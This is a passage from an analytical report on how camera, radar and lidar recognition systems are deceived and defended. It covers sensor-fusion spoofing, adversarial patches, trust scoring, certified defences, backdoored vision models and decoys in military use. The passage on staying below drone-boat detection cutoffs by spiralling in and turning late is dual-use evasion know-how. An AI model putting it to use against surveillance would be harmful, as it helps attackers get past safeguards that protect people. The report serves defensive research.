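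Many newer systems use a neural network to combine the sensors, and such a network may not compare them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, corrupting one sensor at a time. They mostly used simple blurring that a dirty or shaking lens might cause. Strong vertical blur cut one detector's mean average precision by 25%, although its radar data were intact. Deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by only 3%, and adding 50% more false points cut it by 7%.

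Zhou and colleagues explain that such models commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This protects them against false radar points, but the radar may then be unable to restore an object the camera has missed. The 25% figure may be an underestimate of the damage, because the researchers altered only the front camera's pictures. Under all eight distortions, the detector's score levelled off between 0.35 and 0.37. This is what would happen if the model had lost nearly everything in front of the car but still scored normally on its other cameras.

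Fusion still offers some protection. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that models combining a camera with lidar resisted attacks on one sensor better than models that used that sensor alone. But *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents an attack on such models through only the camera, even though lidar supplies most of their three-dimensional information.

### When sensors agree on something false

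Comparing two sensors is useful only if the same deception doesn't affect both. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that adds a few dozen false lidar points in line with a real object, such as a car. The camera image also shows a car in that direction, and a single camera measures distance poorly, so the image doesn't contradict the false range. The attack needed no knowledge of the software and compromised every type of system in the study, including models that fuse the two sensors at three different stages.

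An adversary can also deceive both sensors at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated an attack that combines an infrared projection, which makes a camera detect a false object, with forged lidar points in the same place. Khan altered recorded data instead of using a projector and a laser, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to synchronise them outdoors. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025) found that, at sea, well-placed false AIS messages could fool a basic fusion system if they were coordinated with radar and camera detections of a small object such as a buoy. All three sources would then indicate an object, but its identity would come only from the AIS message.

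An adversary can sometimes fool two sensors without coordinating separate deceptions. Spoofed satellite navigation, for example, shifts the positions reported by a drone's camera and radar by the same amount, so they still agree. Before relying on a check, an army therefore has to ask which single deception would affect both sensors.

### Is anything there?

A presence check tests whether each radar track has a matching camera detection. It is useful for detecting attacks that hide an object from the camera, because the object still reflects radar pulses.

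Reifschneider examined this kind of defence in the 2026 study of uncrewed boats attacking ports and other fixed coastal sites. The study began with adversarial patches added digitally to boat hulls in photographs. An attacker with white-box access hid 18% of the boats from one detector and 23% from another. With grey-box access the attacker hid 18–29%, but only 5–8% against a different type of detector. Each figure comes from only 33 to 37 pictures, so small differences between them mean little. A boat hidden this way would leave an unmatched radar track and set off the presence check.

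None of 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.7%, by the formula used earlier for the decal trial. But the attempts reused a few dozen pictures, and if only about 35 of them count as independent, the limit rises to 8%. Reifschneider also cites earlier research in which a patch made a detector label a car as a bus in more than 90% of trials. Relabelling is therefore possible in principle, and boats may have been harder targets for this method.

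The study assumes that the presence check works and doesn't measure its false alarms. These could be common, because even without a patch the detectors missed 4–9% of the hostile boats in the test pictures, and a camera will miss more in fog or darkness, when radar still works. The check also can't expose a disguise, which is a larger problem. If a drone boat looks like a fishing boat, the radar detects an object, the camera shows a fishing boat, and the two match.

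### Does it move like what it seems to be?

A class-motion check compares an object's label with its movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, PercepGuard, which was designed for self-driving cars. PercepGuard tracks the box that the detector draws around an object and records the box's position, height and width in each frame. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then predicts the type of object from these measurements alone. PercepGuard needs only about five frames, and it raises an alarm if, for example, the detector labels an object a person but the network predicts a car.

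On real driving videos, PercepGuard raised false alarms on about 5% of unaltered objects. It caught nearly all attacks by adversaries who didn't know about it, and 86% of attacks by adversaries who knew about it and used the largest patch tested. The researchers also tested it on the road, using a television or a projector to display false images on the back of a truck. It detected 43 of these 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at about 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

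The label and the motion come from the same camera, so an adversary who controls enough of the picture can change both. When Man and colleagues simulated an attacker who could alter more than half of the pixels, the detection rate fell to 42%. They then gave the network two measurements that didn't come from the camera, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, and the detection rate was 97%. The extra data probably don't explain the whole difference, because the 42% comes from real videos with five types of object and the 97% from a driving simulator with three.

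Another simulator test shows more clearly why the outside data matter. In that test, the network always received both speeds while the attacker took over more and more sensors.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | 98% |
| Camera and the car's speed sensor | 85% |
| All three | 73% |

Losing the lidar made little difference, probably because the changing size of the boxes already indicates relative speed. Detection fell sharply once the attacker could falsify the car's own speed, the only measurement that the camera couldn't easily supply.

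Other researchers have had weaker results with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reported an F₁ score of 0.78 for it in a test with 147 attacked sequences. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on drones that follow people or vehicles by camera, it raised hardly any alarms against an attack designed to look consistent from frame to frame.

### Checking boats by radar

Reifschneider took the idea from PercepGuard but measured motion with radar. The camera supplies a label, such as "recreational", and the radar supplies the boat's course and speed. This makes an attack harder because black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars. Reifschneider assumes that the attacker can't falsify the radar track at all, which is optimistic given the forged echoes described earlier.

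The defence uses two measurements. One is speed, and the other is the closing rate, which is how fast the distance to the protected site is shrinking:

closing rate = speed × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the boat's course and the direction of the site. A boat that heads straight for the site closes at its full speed, and one that passes sideways doesn't close at all. Pleasure boats often go fast but seldom head straight for a berth at that speed, so the closing-rate cutoff can be much lower. For recreational craft, the cutoffs are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Reifschneider set them using ordinary traffic, with a target of 5% false alarms.

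No public recordings of drone-boat attacks exist, so the study built test cases from a week of AIS tracks from the US coast. Each one replays a real boat's innocent approach up to a chosen distance, then switches to a simulated attack. The table shows how often each check flagged attackers that were labelled recreational and turned straight towards the site within 4 nautical miles (7.4 km).

| Attack speed | Speed check | Closing-rate check | Either check |
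|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| 20 knots | 12% | 95% | 94% |
| 30.3 knots | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| False alarms, all traffic | 2.8% | 4.3% | 4.9% |

"Either check" is sometimes a point lower than the closing-rate check because it includes a boat that the closing-rate check couldn't score. The lowest figures overstate what the checks can do, because a boat attacking at 10 knots is below both cutoffs and the alarms it caused came from the innocent part of its track. Most of the 12% that the speed check flagged at 15 and 20 knots were also flagged for the innocent part of their tracks.

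The false-alarm rate was 12.3% for recreational boats, the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker. If 200 recreational boats approach a port each day, the checks will flag about 25. One real attack in a year would then be one of about 9,000 alarms. A patrol can use the checks to decide which boat to look at first, but not to justify firing on it.

Most of the class-motion check's benefit came from measuring motion relative to the site rather than from the camera's label. When Reifschneider replaced the separate cutoffs for each type of vessel with shared ones, the closing-rate check still caught 91% of the attackers disguised as recreational boats at 15 knots and 90% at 20. The label mattered more for slow craft. The check flagged all nine simulated attackers disguised as sailing boats with a cutoff specific to sailing boats and none with the shared cutoff, but nine cases from five real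 voyages are weak evidence.

### What it costs to stay below both cutoffs

Suppose an attacker disguised as a speedboat is 6 nautical miles (11 km) from a pier. In the simulations, an attack ends 0.3 nautical miles from the site, so the boat has to get 5.7 nautical miles closer. How long that takes depends only on how fast it approaches the site.

| Approach | Closing rate | Time | Over the speed cutoff (21.9)? | Over the closing-rate cutoff (10.9)? |
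|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at 42 knots | 42 knots | 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Straight at 20 knots | 20 knots | 17 minutes | No | Yes |
| 30 knots, 70° off the direct line | 10.3 knots | 33 minutes | Yes | No |
| 20 knots, 60° off the direct line | 10 knots | 34 minutes | No | No |
| Straight at 10 knots | 10 knots | 34 minutes | No | No |

An attacker needs at least 31 minutes or so (5.7 / 10.9 hours), instead of eight, to stay below both cutoffs all the way. The 20-knot boat that keeps its course 60 degrees off the direct line spirals inward and arrives no sooner than one that motors straight in at 10 knots. The extra 23 minutes help the defender only if somebody uses them. Neither check raises an alarm in that time, so a patrol that inspects only flagged boats gains nothing.

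The attacker can also disguise the drone boat as a fishing boat. The closing-rate cutoff for fishing boats is 14.1 knots, so a drone boat that the camera labels "fishing" could cover the same distance in about 24 minutes without setting off an alarm.

The most serious gap is a late turn, in which the attacker spirals in below both cutoffs and heads straight for the pier only for the last nautical mile. In simulated attacks at 20 knots that began within 4 nautical miles, the checks still flagged 92% of these boats, but Reifschneider says that a late turn can reduce the warning to about a minute. The detailed results show an even shorter median warning of half a minute, or about six seconds for attacks that began 12 nautical miles out. The closing-rate check looks at the last five or ten minutes of motion and ignores the fastest tenth of the reports, so a sudden turn takes time to register,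 and at 20 knots the boat needs only about two minutes to finish its run.

The speed check is most useful against a boat that spirals in at 30 knots before turning. Its speed sets off an alarm before the turn, giving a median warning of five minutes. But an attacker can keep to a modest speed until the last nautical mile and then accelerate. When the simulated boats began their attack at that distance, at 42 to 45 knots, the checks flagged all of them, but the median warning was zero.

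These figures are better for comparing the two checks than for predicting how either would perform in a real port. The simulated boats changed speed instantly and never weaved. The 121 attacks in the main test that began within 4 nautical miles came from only 56 real voyages. The study used AIS tracks in place of radar tracks, so the data left out radar noise, broken tracks and small craft that don't carry AIS. The study also didn't test whether the camera would label a disguised boat as harmless.

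Finally, it assumed that the software always matches each camera detection to the right radar track. In a crowded harbour, this may be the hardest part. At 6 km, a one-degree error in a camera's bearing shifts a boat's apparent position by about 105 metres, enough for the software to confuse two boats travelling close together. An attacker could exploit this by staying near a real fishing boat, so that the software compares one boat's label with the other's motion.

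### Keeping a record of trust

The checks so far judge one contact at a time. When several drones, vehicles or fixed sensors watch the same area, software can also record how often each of them agrees with the others and give less weight to those that often don't. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, do this with two running totals for each platform. One, α, grows when the platform's reports match what it should have seen, and the other, β, grows when they don't. Its trust score is then

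trust = α / (α + β)

A report counts more if the system already has high confidence in the object it describes. Disagreement can also count more than agreement, so that a platform loses trust faster than it gains it. MATE also keeps a trust score for each track and flags tracks with low scores. It has to estimate what each platform can see, because a drone shouldn't lose trust for failing to report a truck hidden behind a building.

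Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in simulated city junctions, each watched by four platforms. When one platform reported false objects, MATE removed 94% of the error they added to the combined picture. When two platforms did, it removed 76% on average. When one platform instead hid two real objects, the combined picture hardly changed because other platforms could see them, but MATE still identified the platform at fault. The false objects in the two-platform test moved at random, and the researchers warn that platforms that coordinate their false reports would be much harder to catch.

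A single trust score can also stay high when a platform mixes false reports with many true ones. Suppose a captured drone reports 20 real vehicles and one false vehicle in each of ten frames. If α and β both start at 1 and every report counts equally, α reaches 201 and β reaches 11. The drone's trust score is then 95%, even though the false vehicle may be the only one that matters.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called SABER. When a platform repeatedly contradicts the others about an object, SABER keeps and scores a separate record of that platform's reports on the object. The lowest of these scores limits the platform's overall trust. In the example, the record for the false vehicle would have α = 1 and β = 11, a score of 8%.

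A test in simulated traffic compared SABER with MATE. Three to five cars shared lists of the objects they had detected, and one car sent false data about a single object for ten frames.

| Attack | Method | Attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides one real object | MATE | 97% | 15% |
| Hides one real object | SABER | 90% | 3% |
| Adds one false object | MATE | 11% | 10% |
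| Adds one false object | SABER | 100% | 6% |

MATE detected slightly more of the cars that hid an object, but it also flagged four times as many honest ones. When the attack added false objects, MATE flagged attackers hardly more often than honest cars. Multiplying the penalty for disagreement by four didn't solve the problem, because MATE then flagged 36% of the attackers and 32% of the honest cars.

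SABER also excludes a car's own reports when it checks whether that car is sending false data. When Liu and colleagues removed this rule and left the alarm threshold unchanged, detection of false objects fell from 100% to zero, because the attacking car's reports helped to confirm its own false object. Making alarms easier to trigger restored detection but produced more false alarms than the full method.

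An adversary can still evade SABER by sending false data for only one or two frames or by switching from one object to another. The method also needs other platforms that report accurately. If only one other platform can see the disputed object and both have similar records, the software can't tell which is sending false data. That could be common in war, since the drone farthest forward may be the only one that can see the target. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) likewise reports that hand-designed trust rules can fail when there are many adversaries or few opportunities to cross-check, and proposes a model that learns how to combine the evidence. Researchers have begun to simulate conditions closer to military surveillance. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes simulated aircraft that watch the ground,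 share tracks over limited distances and weight them by trust.

All these scores measure agreement, not accuracy. Suppose three drones with daylight cameras report a howitzer, and a fourth with a thermal imager reports nothing warm enough to be one. If the howitzer is inflatable, the fourth drone is right, but software that follows the majority will lower its score. After a few more dummies, the software will give the least weight to the one sensor that could have exposed them. To avoid this, the software has to account for what each sensor can measure and count three cameras running the same detector as closer to one independent source than three.

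## Making the recognition model harder to fool

When only one camera can see a contact, the recognition model's output can't be checked against a second source, so the model itself has to resist deception. Developers can train the model on examples of attacks, clean the images it receives, prove that small patches can't change its output, or allow it to return no identification.

### Training on attacked pictures

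Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training data, with their correct labels. In the usual form, developers look for the model weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and L measures how wrong the model f is. δ is a change the attacker could make, and Δ is the set of changes the developers allow for. The inner part searches for the most harmful change, and the outer part trains the model to withstand it. If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

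Without such training, a small change to the image can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes an attack that lays one faint pattern over entire video frames to disrupt a detector of military and civilian vehicles. The pattern changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. The researchers computed it from vehicles at 1,500 metres, yet at the other distances tested it cut the detector's mean average precision by a median of more than 95%. This is a worst case, because the attacker needs full knowledge of the model and access to the video feed.

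Adversarial training mainly protects against the changes in Δ, the set of changes allowed during training. A model trained to withstand faint patterns may still fail against a bright patch on a roof. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that developers must retrain a finished model to apply the method, and retrain it again whenever a new attack appears.

Retraining works well when the defender has examples of the attack. In the RAND radar simulation described earlier, it restored nearly all the precision lost to metal reflectors. The gain on unfamiliar patterns is much harder to predict. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 94,000 pictures with 94 types of patch and used part of it to retrain three programs that find patches on people. Average precision after the defence rose by a mean of 15 points.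 On one type of patch that wasn't in the training data, it rose from 4% to 71% with one program but only from 18% to 22% with another.

### Removing suspicious regions

Input cleaning leaves the detector unchanged and removes suspicious regions from each picture first. PAD, the method that Jing and colleagues developed, needs no examples of patches. It relies on two clues, the first being that a patch usually has little to do with its surroundings. PAD compares each small window A with each neighbouring window B by their mutual information:

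I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the contents of A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. A small difference between the two means that the window stands apart from its neighbours. The second clue is image quality. PAD recompresses the picture at several settings and looks for regions that change by a different amount from the rest. It averages the maps from the two clues and keeps the most suspicious fifth. A general segmentation model then outlines the regions of the picture, and PAD blacks out any region with at least half its area marked as suspicious.

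In digital tests on three person detectors, PAD outperformed four earlier defences on all eleven patches, but the gain varied a lot. With YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, it raised mean average precision from 38% to 79% for one natural-looking patch but only from 36% to 42% for another.

Zheng and colleagues compared nine cleaning methods on 11 detectors, and their results were less favourable to PAD. It raised average precision from 31% to 76%, about as much as the best method, NutNet, but took around 30 seconds per picture, while NutNet took less than a tenth of a second. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 600 metres while PAD processed one frame. PAD also did worse than many of the other methods on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to misidentify people as patches and black them out.

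A cleaning step that erases people would be a serious flaw in a military system, because the system would miss those people even when no enemy was trying to deceive it. An adversary might also exploit the flaw by putting a conspicuous panel on a vehicle so that the cleaning step erases the whole vehicle.

Some newer methods redraw the picture instead of blacking out parts of it. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace patches with harmless content. It reports better protection than PAD and NutNet against patches that hide people. But the generator and the detectors were trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, and redrawing a picture to resemble that collection can itself improve detection. An army would have to test whether such a generator turns an unusual launcher into an ordinary lorry.

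### When the attacker knows the defence

A defence that stops existing patches may fail against a patch designed to defeat it. Adaptive evaluation tests this by giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence. For example, if the defence removes high-contrast regions from the image, the attacker can look for a smoother pattern that still fools the model.

Many published defences have failed such tests. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences, most of them meant to stop faint patterns spread across the whole picture. Seven relied on making the model's gradients hard to compute or use, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the developers had tried adaptive tests of their own. Developers often tested too weakly, and a failed attack may only mean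 that the tester didn't search well enough.

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which began in 2020 and ran for about four years, tried to make such testing more rigorous. It supported shared tools that researchers still use, including a test platform called Armory, a software library of attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches. When Jing and colleagues tested PAD on APRICOT, it cut the attack's success rate to 2.3%. But the patches were made before PAD, so this wasn't an adaptive test.

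In adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues, attackers easily bypassed some cleaning methods, but PAD was largely unaffected. The researchers attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise. Similar protection failed in 2018, so PAD's result is weaker evidence than it seems, and an attacker with a better search method might still succeed.

They explain the resilience of two other methods, Zmask and Jedi, more convincingly. These methods look for properties that patches need in order to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network, so a patch that avoids detection also becomes less effective. Natural-looking patches involve a similar trade-off. In one comparison without any defence, a garish patch reduced average precision to 34%, while a natural-looking one reduced it only to 73%. Cleaning helped little against the natural-looking patch,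 partly because there was less damage to repair.

### Proving that a small patch cannot matter

A certified defence relies on a proof instead of a search for attacks. It guarantees that, for certain pictures, no patch below a stated size can change the result, whatever is printed on it. The best-known method, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), works by covering parts of the picture.

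Suppose a picture shows a truck, and developers have four overlapping masks, A to D, arranged so that at least one covers the attacker's patch wherever it is placed. They first run the model on the clean picture with each mask and each pair of masks. For k masks, this takes k(k + 1)/2 checks, or ten for four masks. Developers certify the picture if the model outputs "truck" in all ten.

Now an attacker adds a patch that lies under mask B. With B in place the patch is gone, so the model sees exactly what it saw in the clean test and answers "truck", even with a second mask. The attacker may control the answers under the other three masks, but that doesn't help:

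- If all four answers agree, they agree on "truck", because B gives "truck".
- If A, C and D give "bus", the software examines the dissenting answer by adding a second mask to B. The answer stays "truck" every time, so the software accepts it.
- If only A gives "bus", the software examines that answer instead. Adding B to A removes the patch and gives "truck", so the software rejects "bus" and returns the majority's answer.

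In 2021 this method certified 62% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, against a patch covering 2% of the picture.

The proof requires the model to recognise an object even when two masks hide parts of it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to traffic signs. With 36 masks there are 666 checks, and one wrong answer is enough to lose the certificate. An ordinary classifier earned certificates for only 4.8% of the signs, because covering the middle of a sign hides the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. After training on masked signs, the same type of model earned them for 60.0%. A military classifier could have the same problem if a mask hides the gun that distinguishes a tank from a troop carrier.

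When Saxena and colleagues added actual patches, the trained and defended model was right 85.7% of the time, but they had designed those patches to fool a model without the defence. An attacker who designs patches against the defended model could lower that figure, but not below 60.0% on those test pictures as long as the patch stays within the size limit. The trained and defended model was also less accurate on clean signs, at 93.7% compared with 99.2% for the ordinary model without a defence.

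The computation required is also falling. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Like the others, it relies on the defender knowing how large the patch can be.

These percentages describe test pictures whose correct labels are known. Xiang and colleagues state that they don't aim to guarantee the answer for an individual picture in the field. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture that already carries a successful patch. Those methods require the model to give the same answer with and without masks, and covering the patch changes the answer. Zhou and Wei's method can certify some of these pictures by using up to four masks at once, and did so for 35.1% of ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide.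 Choosing one to four of the 36 masks in the traffic-sign study would give 66,711 combinations.

All these results concern image classifiers. ObjectSeeker protects object detectors against patches that hide an object. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), it improved certified robustness by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 1%. When Zheng and colleagues tested it against a single known patch, it reached an average precision of 69%, while NutNet reached 87%. An army might still prefer ObjectSeeker if it expects an opponent to design a patch specifically for its system.

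Because of the size limit, certification does not cover some of the strongest attacks described earlier. A mask that removed a pattern covering a whole vehicle would remove the vehicle too. Certification against small patches also does not help against an inflatable tank, which carries no patch.

### Warnings from the model itself

A model that can't avoid every error might at least flag uncertain results. Its confidence score is a poor guide to uncertainty, because the score is what an attacker tries to change. A patch that creates false alarms, for example, is a pattern computed to produce high scores.

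Better calibration doesn't solve this. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs z by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Developers choose T so that the model's probabilities match the share of correct answers on a set of test pictures. Suppose a patch on a lorry makes a two-class model output 4 for "tank" and 1 for "lorry". With T = 1 the probability of "tank" is 95%, and with T = 2 it is 82%. The model is less confident but still gives the wrong answer, because dividing the outputs by T never changes which class comes first.

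Very stable confidence can be a sign that a picture contains a planted trigger. One team in the TrojAI programme, described below, ran a model several times with random parts of the network switched off. The team assumed that confidence would change less for pictures with a trigger than for ordinary ones, since a trigger tends to dominate the result.

Another approach tests whether an input differs from the data the developers consider normal. This may expose a strange pattern, but a well-made decoy of a standard tank closely resembles that data. Crews in Ukraine have welded improvised anti-drone cages onto tanks, and a model trained on older pictures might rate a real tank with a cage as more unusual than a good inflatable copy without one. An army that dismissed unusual contacts as fakes could therefore ignore the real tank and accept the inflatable one.

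When a test raises a warning, the model can abstain and leave the decision to a person. Certified detection guarantees such a warning for any harmful patch within the size limit, but it doesn't recover the right label. The basic version compares the model's answer for the original picture with its answer under each single mask, so 36 masks need only 37 predictions. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some pictures whose masked versions get inconsistent answers from the model.

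Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a model that only raises alerts abstain every time. If an analyst can examine 50 doubtful contacts an hour and an enemy puts odd patterns on 200 worthless objects to trigger abstentions, the analyst may have to examine many of them before reaching the real launcher.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning happens before the model enters service. An attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training pictures and changes their labels, so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. Researchers call the result a backdoor or trojan, and the pattern its trigger. The model can pass ordinary tests because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. Armed forces are exposed to this risk because they often lack enough pictures of their own and start from public data or models that others have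 trained.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO tried this on a military detector in *AutoDetect* (2025). They collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They then put a small patch into some of the training pictures and relabelled the objects in those pictures as military trucks.

The attack worked poorly. With 20% of the pictures poisoned, the newer of two detectors misclassified at most 10% of pictures with the trigger patch as trucks. With 40% poisoned, the highest rate for either detector was 52%, but the detectors also became much worse on clean pictures, which a routine test would reveal. Often, they mislabelled clean pictures as trucks at least as frequently as pictures with the patch, which suggests that they learned more from the wrong labels than from the patch. These results do not fully support Liezenga and colleagues' conclusion that military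 detectors are vulnerable to this attack. They note that attacks on classifiers need far fewer poisoned pictures and can leave the labels unchanged, and that such methods would be a greater danger if they worked on detectors.

The team's defence, AutoDetect, searches the training data for patches before anyone trains a model on it. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to rebuild it. Because the autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, it rebuilds unusual patches badly. AutoDetect averages the error within each 25-by-25-pixel square, takes the highest average, and compares it with errors from pictures known to be clean. For the military data, 99 clean pictures were enough for this comparison.

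Liezenga and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the military pictures, AutoDetect scored 0.941 and PAD scored 0.902. On a large set of everyday photographs, AutoDetect scored 0.965 and PAD scored 0.633. Three anomaly detectors did no better than guessing on the everyday photographs. They were designed for factory inspection, where pictures all look alike apart from a small defect.

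AutoDetect is poor at detecting small patches. The table compares its results on everyday photographs with the attack's success against the newer detector on military pictures, with 30% of the training data poisoned.

| Patch width (pixels) | Attack success | AutoDetect's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.503 |
| 15 | 19% | 0.527 |
| 20 | 17% | 0.802 |
| 25 | 23% | 0.965 |
| 30 | 22% | 0.938 |
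| 40 | 21% | 0.951 |

Liezenga and colleagues suggest that very small patches may matter less because they are too weak to poison a model. But the smallest patch had the highest success rate, although the patch itself may have contributed little to that result. Using smaller squares raises the score for a 15-pixel patch somewhat, to 0.831, but makes AutoDetect worse on larger patches. The tests used only digital patches, and the team didn't check whether removing the flagged pictures would produce a clean model.

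False alarms are much easier to tolerate when screening training data than in combat. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training pictures are poisoned, and the screening software correctly classifies 95% of the poisoned pictures and 95% of the clean ones. It flags 590 pictures, of which 95 are poisoned. Developers can inspect all 590 in a day, without the time pressure of an approaching drone.

An army that buys a finished model may never see the training data. The US intelligence research agency IARPA started its TrojAI programme to find triggers in such models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a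 pattern that would make the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful method, especially on larger models.

The programme also found "natural trojans" in models that nobody had tampered with. A model may learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Natural trojans caused false positives in the detection tests. They also mean an army can't rule out hidden triggers just by keeping its training data secure.

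Removing a trigger remains an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. They score attempts by

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

On models that classify road signs, the best result Reese and colleagues describe in detail reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96%. With simple pruning, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time and accuracy was 71%. But the better method was trained on 288 similar models, half of them with known triggers, and an army that has received one suspicious model is unlikely to have such a collection. Even when removal seems to work, the defender can't be certain it was complete. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks on where data and models came from with filtering and monitoring during use.

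### The limit set by a faithful replica

Even if every defence works perfectly, so that the training data are clean, no patch can affect the model and its scores are calibrated, the model may still be unable to tell a real launcher from an inflatable copy. As with the decoy drones, how much the picture helps depends on its likelihood ratio. If a copy looks the same to the camera as a real launcher, that ratio is 1 and the picture doesn't change the odds that the object is real. If an area contains 20 real launchers and 30 such copies, each object has a 40% chance of being real, both before and after the model examines it.

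More training can't change this. If developers labelled every copy correctly and trained the model on all 50 objects, the best score it could learn for "real launcher" would be 0.4 for each of them. That score would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose which object to attack. It would also be too high as soon as the enemy inflated more copies.

Few replicas are perfect, and a sharper camera may reveal a seam or a missing shadow. A hardened model can use such a difference to recognize a replica if the sensor records it. Otherwise, recognizing the replica requires evidence from a source other than the image.

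## How an operator can verify a doubtful contact

An operator who doubts a contact can ask for another look, another sensor or another person's opinion. Some of these checks greatly change the estimated odds that the contact is hostile, while others take just as long and add no information.

### What a second check is worth

In an illustrative example, one contact in 50 is hostile, and a recognition system flags 90% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 contacts, it flags 18 of the 20 hostile ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged contact therefore has about a 27% chance of being hostile (18 out of 67).

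The operator then orders a separate check, which confirms 80% of hostile contacts and 8% of harmless ones. Any result multiplies the odds of hostility by its likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(result | hostile) / P(result | harmless)

After the flag, the odds that the contact is hostile are 18 to 49, or 0.37. The check is ten times as likely to confirm a hostile contact as one that isn't hostile, so a confirmation raises the odds to 3.7, a probability of about 79%. If the check doesn't confirm the contact, the probability falls to about 7%, still more than three times the original 2%.

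Checking a doubtful contact works only if the check and the system make their errors independently. A second model that examines the same picture of an inflatable gun may accept it as real for the same reason as the first. Decoys also make the original flag weaker evidence of a real target. The table shows the effect if they raise the share of harmless contacts that the system flags from 5% to 50%.

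| Situation | Chance of hostility after a flag | After a check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 27% | 79% |
| Check that always repeats the system's answer | 27% | 27% |
| Decoys in the area, independent check | 3.5% | 27% |
| Decoys that also pass the check 60% of the time | 3.5% | 4.7% |

When decoys are present, the operator needs two independent confirmations to reach the 79% that one gives without them. The last row is realistic because some decoys are now designed to fool a second sensor. UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports that many have built-in heat sources that imitate a vehicle's infrared signature.

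An operator can check a doubtful contact by looking for evidence that the adversary would have had to fake separately. The deceiver needs to do nothing more for an inflatable gun to look real in a second daylight picture, but a convincing heat signature requires a heater, radio traffic requires a transmitter, and fresh wheel tracks require a vehicle.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, makes a similar distinction for people who review a machine's proposals. A reviewer can recheck the machine's data and judge whether the result seems right, or can check a feature the machine hasn't used. The new feature is useful only if it helps separate targets from civilians. Wolf discusses a disputed report by +972 Magazine about Lavender, an Israeli system said to rate Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants. According to that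 report, operators checked only that the person was male. About half of all civilians would pass that check, so the check's likelihood ratio is about 2 at best, and lower if the system already selected mostly men.

### Choosing a check

The costs in this table are rough and depend on what the unit already has nearby.

| Action | What the adversary must also have falsified | Time | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
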